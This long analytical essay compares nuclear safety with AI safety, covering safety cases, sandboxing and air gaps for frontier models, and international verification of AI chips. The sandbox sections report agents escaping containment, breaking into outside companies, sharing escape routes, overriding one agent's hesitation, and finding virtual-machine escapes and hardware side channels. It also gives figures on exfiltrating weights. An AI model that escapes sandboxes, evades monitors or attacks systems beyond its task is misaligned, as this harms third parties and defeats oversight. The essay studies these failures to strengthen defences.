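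Nuclear safety documents can state exact margins. American rules for pools that store used fuel generally require k to stay at or below 0.95 even if plain water replaces the neutron-absorbing water that normally fills the pool. The operator has to show this with 95 per cent probability and 95 per cent confidence, allowing for errors in the calculation. No AI developer can state a comparable margin for a dangerous ability.

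Safety cases for AI are nevertheless a serious proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

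The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They call for developers to review training data, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and monitor runs as they happen. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody responded to an urgent alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. By 18 November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

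With thresholds, a developer can usually proceed until a test finds something dangerous, so a poor test works in its favour. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't proceed until it has shown that doing so is safe, so poor evidence counts against it. Because the tests are so unreliable, safety cases are better, if somebody independent decides whether the proof is good enough.

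The weak point of OpenAI's version is that its managers would review their own colleagues' work, while Last Energy has to convince a government department. The managers' vetoes have some value, and the company has delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra. But they work for a company that loses money when they say no. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, described the company's culture as "broken". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

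Independent reviewers would still have to decide what kind of evidence to accept. Once a model is known to have a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that safeguards will work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would have to stop the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also set up decoys after a July 2026 incident in which its agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In tests without production safeguards, Sol went after the decoys 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

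Zero attempts is a good result, but how much it proves depends on the number of tests. If 300 tests produce no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a company running 1,000 agents on similar tasks could expect about ten attempts. Reactor engineers also have to estimate the risk of rare events, but they can combine measured failure rates for pumps and valves with calculations of what happens when each one fails. Failures of AI safeguards are harder to combine this way, because one technique for tricking a model may defeat every filter at once.

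OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, proposes a more specific test, with capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first threshold, the company wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, that is, detect unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. This is easier to answer than how far the model is from some unknown danger. But OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and Pachocki expects the main methods of checking them to get worse in the 0.68 to 0.70 range.

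## Cutting the system off from networks

If models become harder to monitor as they improve, developers will sometimes run one that is more dangerous than its tests suggested. Network isolation limits the harm when that happens. The developer runs the system on computers with no connections to outside networks, or only a few controlled ones. This makes it harder for outsiders to steal the weights and keeps the system from acting on the outside world.

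A slow connection hinders theft of a model far more than it hinders an attack on another computer, because a thief has to copy out the model's weights, a very large file, while an attacking system needs to send only a little text. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of protection against theft. The lowest stops amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the best-resourced state hackers. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder points out that these levels don't show whether a particular sandbox, the closed-off environment in which a developer runs an AI agent, would contain the agent.

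### Keeping the weights in

The one-terabyte file in the earlier example takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit a second and about three months at a megabit a second. In May 2025 Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. A limit like this works best before a model is released, when little other data has to leave. If a test site can send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief using the whole allowance would need nearly three years to copy the file.

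After a model is released, a thief can hide the file in its answers to users. Altman said in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 600 gigabytes of text. A thief who used 1 per cent of that traffic would need five and a half months to get the whole file out. The limit still helps, but less so as a model gets more users.

The best-known leaks of AI models came from people who had permission to have the files, not from anyone breaking through a network barrier. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had supplied for testing. Nuclear sites have the same problem with insiders, so many of them require two people to be present whenever anyone handles weapons material.

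### From a filter to a separate site

The table lists the main forms of isolation, from the loosest to the strictest.

| Form | What still crosses the boundary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered access | Traffic to approved sites | Filters block some legitimate work |
| One controlled route | Items that an intermediary program fetches, such as software | The intermediary needs as much protection as the boundary |
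| Stored copy of the web | Nothing live; the model uses saved pages and simulated sites | Staff have to build the copy and keep it up to date |
| One-way link | Data in one direction, because the hardware cannot carry it the other way | Nobody can use the system interactively from outside |
| Separate site | Whatever people carry in and out | Researchers have to work there, and customers cannot connect |

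The strictest form is an air gap, a complete physical separation from outside networks. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world. He doubted that the added security would justify the expense. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he was referring to a company making the change alone, since its rivals would not bear the same burden.

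Less strict forms of isolation are also hard to maintain. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whom InfoCom also cites, said that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments. Each change can open a gap. The engineer still thought the problem was tractable.

Some of these boundaries are physical, while others are only settings. Coder's chief executive favours a scale, published in March 2026, that rates how firmly a sandbox enforces its limits. At level 1, the program inside can ignore the limit. At level 2, software enforces it but an operator could change it. At level 3, the core of the operating system enforces it and nobody can undo it while the program runs. He argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, though his company has an interest in the subject.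 Erik Vaughan, a security entrepreneur quoted in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, similarly complains that OpenAI had switched off the internet in software on a shared cloud computer instead of unplugging a cable.

### Walls around plutonium, gaps around control rooms

Nuclear engineers rely on several barriers. To escape a typical power reactor, radioactive material would have to get out of a ceramic pellet, a sealed metal tube, a steel vessel with its pipes, and a concrete containment building. Governments protect stored plutonium with fences, guards, a locked building and a vault.

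Several barriers are much better than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. If three barriers each fail independently once in a hundred trials, all three fail together once in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables all three once in a thousand trials, they fail together about once in a thousand, and the extra barriers add far less protection than they seemed to.

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of the building that stores American bomb-grade uranium. Some cameras were out of order, and the guards had grown used to false alarms. The fences, cameras and guards all failed that night, but the building's thick walls did not depend on them.

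Operators also separate the computers that control nuclear plants from outside networks. According to Computertrends, Vaughan points out that the US regulator requires power plants to protect reactor safety systems from outside communication with an air gap or a one-way link. The Slammer worm, a self-spreading program, showed the need for this in January 2003, when it got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, so nobody was in danger, but the managers had been relying on a separation that did not exist.

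The control computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, yet a program called Stuxnet reached them and damaged the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers and journalists generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Programs can still reach disconnected computers through the files and equipment that people carry into any working plant.

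Stuxnet also spread beyond Natanz. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, many of them outside Iran. The separation at Natanz therefore failed in both directions, but it still had some value. It forced the attackers to prepare for years, and Iran replaced the broken machines within months. Isolation made the attack difficult and rare, which is what a defender can reasonably expect. The attackers at Natanz were outside the plant, but a developer isolating an AI system is also worried about the system itself.

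### The boxed AI and its messages

Computer scientists were studying how to confine programs decades before modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program that handles private data from leaking it. He showed that blocking its messages would not be enough, because a program can also signal through side effects, such as how heavily it uses a machine it shares with other programs.

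Writers on AI adopted the idea as a "boxed" AI, which people would consult but never connect to a network. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge objected in 1993 that confinement was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years, he thought, the prisoner could give helpful advice that would incidentally set him free.

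In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI in text conversations lasting at least two hours, and the gatekeepers were volunteers who had said that nothing could persuade them to let it out. Yudkowsky has reported that he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. He never published the transcripts, and the players were few and self-selected, so the games show only that some confident people can change their minds. They are little evidence of how a trained team with a rulebook would behave.

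The philosopher David Chalmers gave the objection its most general form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). A system that lets no information out is useless to its builders, and information leaves the box as soon as they look at what the system produces. Nuclear power doesn't have this problem because a reactor produces electricity, which can leave the site without carrying instructions, whereas an AI system's product is information. Installing software written by a boxed model breaches the model's isolation, as carrying files across the air gap did at Natanz.

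Developers can further restrict an isolated system by allowing it only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this kind of "oracle" in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and concluded that it would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. An answer is safest when people can check it without trusting its source. A mathematical proof written in a formal language meets this condition, since a small program can check every step, but advice on company strategy and long pieces of software do not. The method therefore protects people best in the few fields where answers are much easier to check than to produce.

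### When isolation failed

By 2026 developers were using sandboxes routinely, and several failed. OpenAI described an early case in July. It had told a model to post the results of a research task only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task's instructions called for publishing them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model got past the sandbox's restrictions to publish there. OpenAI noted that its earlier models would stop at such a limit and return to the user, while this one often kept trying. The harm was slight, but a sandbox that had seemed strong enough may have held partly because earlier models gave up.

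The most serious incident came during cyber tests that month. OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards to learn what they could do at full strength. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the environment had no direct internet access, only a controlled route for obtaining software. The agents got out, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

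The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. They didn't need a hostile goal, either assigned or their own, to do this.

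Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately also shared what they found, so when one discovered a way out, others could use it. Some refused to take part in the attack. One hesitated because the attack went beyond its task, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. The security of a sandbox with many agents therefore depends on the least cautious of them.

OpenAI had warnings weeks before its alarm went off on 19 July. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such activity late that month, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much it mattered. The alarm came 54 days after the first unauthorised access and three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios asked whether companies' test environments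 can keep pace with their models. The missed warnings suggest that the staff's response in July was as weak as the sandbox.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, tightened its sandboxes and extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its research. It adopted a design rule that one failed program or supporting service should not be enough to open a path to the internet. Independent barriers at a nuclear site follow the same principle. OpenAI also removed live internet access from training and built a stored copy of the web for models to use.

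On 20 September a model in training found a configuration mistake in that offline environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and set teams of its strongest models to attack its own research systems. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from the company's monitors, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The statement does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that monitors would notice. The models did find ways out of the virtual machines that separated them from the host computers, and a way to signal through shared hardware, the kind of side effect that Lampson had described.

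OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced the offline policy in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access about two weeks earlier.

### When isolation was never there

Anthropic's incidents looked similar from outside but had a different cause. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, with three organisations affected in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left them connected, so they did not have to break through any barrier to get online.

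The runs began in April and involved three models. Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

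Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. This mistake explains much of their behaviour, but not all. In each of its four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 at one point correctly reasoned that publishing its package would be an attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it wasn't. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

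Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic promised to monitor tests more closely and check outside partners more strictly. Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured evaluations, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* groups Google's case with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

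Developers can prevent this kind of incident with little effort by trying every path to the internet from inside the environment before a test begins and watching the network traffic during it. Anthropic names both among the checks that would have helped. OpenAI's July sandbox is a harder case, since the company had tested and validated it. Calling all these incidents "escapes" exaggerates the weakness of the technical barriers and plays down the management failures.

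Wrongly believing that a system is isolated can be worse than having no such belief. Anthropic's staff didn't watch the runs closely in real time, and the instructions falsely assured the models that they were isolated, which encouraged them to treat real companies as part of the test. The managers at Davis-Besse had made a similar mistake about their contractor's network connection.

### Why plutonium is easier to contain

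Plutonium can corrode its container or leak as dust, but engineers can measure how quickly this happens and replace the container in time. An AI agent, unlike plutonium, may search for a way out and try another route when one fails, and each new generation of models tends to be better at finding weaknesses. Past tests of a sandbox are therefore weaker evidence of future containment than past inspections of a vault.

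Developers can use their strongest models to look for holes in their sandboxes, as OpenAI now does continuously, and each hole they repair stays closed to later models too. But the models testing a sandbox are usually no stronger than the one it will hold, and often weaker. The properties of plutonium are known, so the builders of a vault can design for them. A developer, however, tests a new model in isolation because it does not yet know what the model can do, so it also does not know how strong the isolation has to be.

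The number of attempts matters as well, and a vault door does not face 141,000 of them in a few months. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. If better controls cut the chance of a serious breach to one in a million per run, the chance of at least one breach over the same number of runs would still be about 13 per cent.

A warhead deters an enemy while locked in a bunker, so a state can isolate it without losing its value. Most of AI's value comes from answering customers, reading current information and operating other software. OpenAI's recent models power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf. A company could not sell such a product if it kept it permanently isolated. Armed forces or intelligence agencies could accept an isolated system more easily, since they already run separate classified networks.

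Accountants can discover a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains. Their measurements have errors, and at a plant that processes eight tonnes a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten of the IAEA's significant quantities, but a better measurement can still reveal the loss. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so the only evidence may be a record of the file being read or sent, which a skilled intruder can try to erase. Credentials can also be stolen without being removed, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed that theirs had been taken.

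Plutonium accounting can reassure people that no material is missing. Network records can show that a developer detected no theft of a model's weights, but counting the weights later can't confirm that none occurred, because copying leaves the originals in place. A government that relied on an isolated model staying secret would have to trust that the isolation had worked.

### Isolation for a limited time

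The case for isolation is strongest during training and testing, when developers need something to replace missing protections. The model may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI notes, and testers often remove safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's cyber tests, for example, ran without the filters that block misuse in its public products.

Isolation is also easiest before release, when nobody outside the company depends on the model yet, only a few copies of the weights exist, and the developer can limit how much data leaves. According to Engadget, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most tests, but in August it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stricter environments. Still, a developer can accept a delay of weeks before release more easily than a product that can never go online.

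Other safeguards can reduce reliance on the sandbox. After the July incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The company also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI's own reviews, done when it already knew what to look for, so these safeguards might work less well against a new kind of attempt. Monitoring and isolation can still support each other, because a boundary that takes days to cross gives monitors more time to notice the attempt.

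By November OpenAI had organised its safeguards by stage. It relies on sandboxes during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and on protections against misuse after release. This order makes sense because the sandbox has to open as the model becomes useful, and other safeguards have to replace it. But it depends heavily on the move from research to internal use being handled well, since employees then connect the model to the company's own code and data before the public has seen it.

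Isolation also makes some tests less realistic. A model that can browse only saved pages may behave differently on live websites, and offline tests may miss abilities that appear only when a model uses real systems. Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to weigh this loss against the risk of testing online. Developers could test offline first and open a few monitored connections later, so that a model has some record of good behaviour before it can reach other people's computers.

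Isolating a dangerous model can keep it from reaching other people's computers, but it does little to stop the self-improvement loop, so the developer can go on making the model more dangerous. An isolated model can still write code, design experiments and help train its successor, as long as the people and chips are on the same side of the boundary. In Computertrends, Vaughan makes the related point that an air gap protects against AI outside the network but not against a system its owner runs inside it.

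OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget, but it has not said which improvements would be enough. Until it does, the drawbacks of staying offline may influence when it broadens access as much as the state of the safeguards does.

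## Checking that others stay below the limit

A developer can test and isolate its own models, but a rival government knows only what the developer publishes or what spies find out. If two governments agree on a limit, each needs its own evidence that the other is keeping to it. IAEA inspectors have collected such evidence since the 1960s, and most plans for checking on AI development borrow from their methods of material accounting, sealing, sampling and inspection.

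### How inspectors balance the books

A state under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Each plant measures what enters and leaves, so inspectors can calculate how much it should hold. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700 and ships out 690. It should then hold 510. If the operator measures only 506, the 4-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for".

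A shortfall rarely means theft. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and gets into waste, and instruments read slightly high or low. Inspectors compare the shortfall with the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures include the material a first-time bomb maker would lose in processing. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the figures were about eight times too high.

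The balance works well only for small plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a standard error of 1 per cent in measuring the flow comes to 80 kilograms. An inspector who raised the alarm whenever 8 kilograms seemed to be missing would do so in nearly half of all years even if nobody had taken anything. To keep false alarms to one year in twenty, the inspector would have to ignore shortfalls below about 130 kilograms. A thief could then take up to about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, before the inspector had a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

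Balancing the accounts every month reduces the problem, because the error then applies to a flow of only about 670 kilograms. By the same reasoning, the detectable loss is then about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also measure a container once, close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a mark, and point a camera at the storage area. On later visits they check the seals and the recordings, and remeasure only a random sample of the containers.

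In April 2005 the operators of the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in Britain, followed up a discrepancy in their nuclear material accounts and found dissolved fuel containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium on the floor of a sealed chamber. A pipe had been leaking for months, so the accounts revealed the loss too late to have stopped a theft.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Accounts also omit whatever a state doesn't declare, as they did in Iraq in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly checked the research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

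After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go wherever they wished. A defector told American officials that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. Few analysts had thought to look for them. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying the machines away. That September, inspectors who refused to hand back documents on the weapons design spent four days surrounded in a Baghdad car park. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had planned, after invading Kuwait, to make a bomb from the fuel the IAEA was counting.

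In 1992 the IAEA's governing board responded by confirming that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. A state that accepts it declares its whole nuclear industry, including mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

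Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can then find single particles of uranium on the cloths and measure their enrichment. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles this way at a workshop that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples.

### Counting chips

Under the AI proposals, every advanced chip would be registered when it left the factory, and its owner would report whenever it was sold, moved or scrapped. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes how inspectors would then visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. The model for these visits is START, the 1991 treaty under which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's long-range missiles.

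In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. At a reprocessing plant, inspectors measure a flowing liquid, and every measurement has an error. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, so a complete count should match the records exactly. Inspectors often need to check only a random sample. If 1,000 chips are missing from a site that should have 100,000, each random check has a 1 per cent chance of finding one missing, and 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The table applies this reasoning to smaller losses.

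| Chips missing from a site that should have 100,000 | Random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 17,000 |

The last row uses the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. At that size, inspectors need chips that can identify themselves electronically.

Such chips could also be used to verify their location. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that locates chips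 by such delays, which customers could choose to install.

Several million advanced chips are already in use, and no register has tracked them since they left the factory. Inspectors had a similar problem when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after years of secret enrichment. They examined the operating records of its enrichment plants to judge whether its first declaration was complete. The equivalent for chips would be sales records, which are least reliable for smuggled chips.

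Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools. She rates a mandatory list of the hardware in each data centre as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the power to demand it, though the list poses no technical difficulty. She is more hopeful about copying the agency's database of news reports, scientific papers and company announcements, which automatic searches update twice a day and analysts use to check states' declarations. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission.

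### Finding data centres that nobody declared

A register can't include chips that a state never reports, so inspectors would need some way to find them. Large sites, such as the 45-megawatt one in the earlier example, are the easiest to detect. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of the largest data centres from satellite images and building permits. Krawec suggests adding radar and thermal images.

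A government could hide a cluster of 1,000 chips, which draws about 1.4 megawatts, inside a modest factory. Satellite images are of limited use even for large sites if analysts don't recognize what they show, as with the Iraqi calutrons. The IAEA depends on national intelligence agencies for tips about secret sites, and an AI inspectorate probably would too. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring other countries' compute, which would not require an agreement.

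Checks can also give people a reason to hide their work. ПРАЙМ's *Economist оценил возможность ограничения развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary, reports that *The Economist* wrote in September 2026 that enforcing limits on training very powerful AI might be harder than tracking stocks of nuclear weapons. The magazine considered a proposal to sell all AI training chips with built-in monitoring, and warned that this could encourage secret chip-making. A secret factory for advanced chips would be far harder to build than a secret data centre, because it needs machines that very few firms can make. The risk is greater in a state such as China, which has its own chip industry and could divert some chips before they reached the register. An agreement would therefore have to cover chip factories, as the Additional Protocol covers centrifuge workshops.

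### What the chips have been doing

Counting chips shows where they are, but inspectors also have to know whether anyone has used them for a forbidden training run. Records of chip use are as uncertain as a plutonium plant's accounts of its material. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-class chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the operator's records account for all but 1 per cent of these, the remaining 1.3 × 10^25 operations are more than half the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and over twelve times the largest run that MIRI's draft would allow. Even an error of 1 per cent is optimistic, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and an operator could hide a good deal of work by claiming that the declared jobs ran slowly.

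Researchers are developing several ways to narrow this gap. In the most direct one, the operator would record every job in a coded form that it can't alter afterwards. Inspectors would pick jobs at random, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat them and compare the results. By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, if 1 per cent of the records are false, repeating 300 jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Devices on the network cables would copy the traffic between chips, so that the operator could not simply leave a job out of the record.

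Repeating a calculation can give a slightly different answer, because chips round off numbers and the order in which they add them can vary between runs. The checking program therefore has to accept small differences, and researchers have to show that a cheater cannot hide anything useful inside them.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot of this method on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that hopes to develop such systems. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. These trials are encouraging, but a rack holds a few dozen chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. The companies also have an interest in the outcome, so the attempts to defeat the checks are more informative than the demonstrations.

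A developer will not hand its training methods to inspectors, some of whom may work for a rival state. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets a chip prove what program it ran without revealing the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable now, on a limited scale, for work that is not very sensitive, but expects a scalable system for the most sensitive work to take a few years of intense effort. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the initiative, proposes special-purpose devices in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they can run checks on sensitive records without seeing their contents.

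Inspectors would also like to tell training from everyday use without opening any records. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together and traffic between them is heavy. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups on unrelated requests. Scher and Thiergart describe power draw and network traffic as possible signs of training, but an operator who knew what inspectors were looking for could run dummy jobs to disguise them. The difference is also shrinking because, in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of the run producing answers for grading, which looks like everyday use.

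Inspectors could instead make large-scale training physically difficult by allowing only slow connections between small groups of chips. A model with a trillion weights has to exchange roughly a terabyte of corrections at every step, which takes about two hours over a gigabit link. A run of 100,000 steps would take 25 years. But in 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a small model in separate groups that communicated 500 times less often, with no loss of quality. If that worked for a very large model, communication would take less than three weeks. DeepSeek's engineers had already worked around the slower connections on the H800, so the limit would need regular review.

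| Check | Nuclear counterpart | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with spot counts | Inventory of fuel assemblies | Needs no new technology, but no international body can demand the lists |
| Timing signals to locate a chip | Seals and cameras | Software exists, and customers can leave it out |
| Search for undeclared data centres | Satellite images and intelligence tips | Works for sites of tens of megawatts, hardly at one megawatt |
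| Repeating a sample of recorded jobs | Measuring a sample of containers again | Pilots on single racks |
| Telling training from everyday use by power and traffic | Measuring enrichment | Research, with known ways to cheat |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Measuring equipment that both sides have checked | Proposal |

In September 2026, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published a memo on how to get from the lower rows of this table to something governments could use. According to the organisation's *Research and Insights*, the memo argues that countries outside the race between the United States and China can build the technology that would make an agreement between the two enforceable. *The Economist* reported the organisation's view that monitoring is achievable, but only with investment and research, and added that AI is developing faster than its potential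 regulators.

### What the nuclear record supports

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on nuclear history to make the fullest case that this effort is worthwhile. It compares how states check three kinds of agreement. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons rely on declared material and inspectors, while treaties between Washington and Moscow rely on satellites, declared weapons and on-site counts. Bans on nuclear tests rely mainly on a network of about 300 sensor stations that detect sound, tremors and airborne particles.

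He found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, which for the spread of nuclear weapons is the one with the Additional Protocol. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. Inspections before 1991 repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although each programme was exposed by other means or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

This is a good record, but it includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and it would not include violations that nobody detected. It is stronger evidence that inspectors can catch large violations than that no state has got away with small ones.

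Baker then considers whether states would accept similar checks on AI. He covers only large-scale training on specialised chips, with mechanisms on the chips to help inspectors. The locations of data centres may be sensitive, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they based their weapons. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear plants, or less. Because there is no legal precedent for such checks, he recommends starting with a limited system and strengthening it later. IAEA inspections covered only research reactors at first, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

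His optimism depends on engineers first developing checks that are secure, private and affordable, and on governments setting up a partial system that they can complete quickly if they find the will. He also concedes that states are probably less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they regard AI as less urgent.

Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear agreement overcame one as great. That test is fair for each difficulty alone, but an AI agreement would face them all at once, and different nuclear agreements often overcame different difficulties. The two superpowers, for example, opened their missile bases but never let each other examine how their warheads worked. An AI inspector would have to get much closer to a developer's trade secrets, the equivalent of the warhead design, because the forbidden activity takes place inside the same machines.

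The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University drew on a wider set of precedents, 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and suggested a three-layer hybrid inspection regime for AI. Like Baker, its researchers did not address whether the United States and China would sign such a treaty.

### Objections to an IAEA for AI

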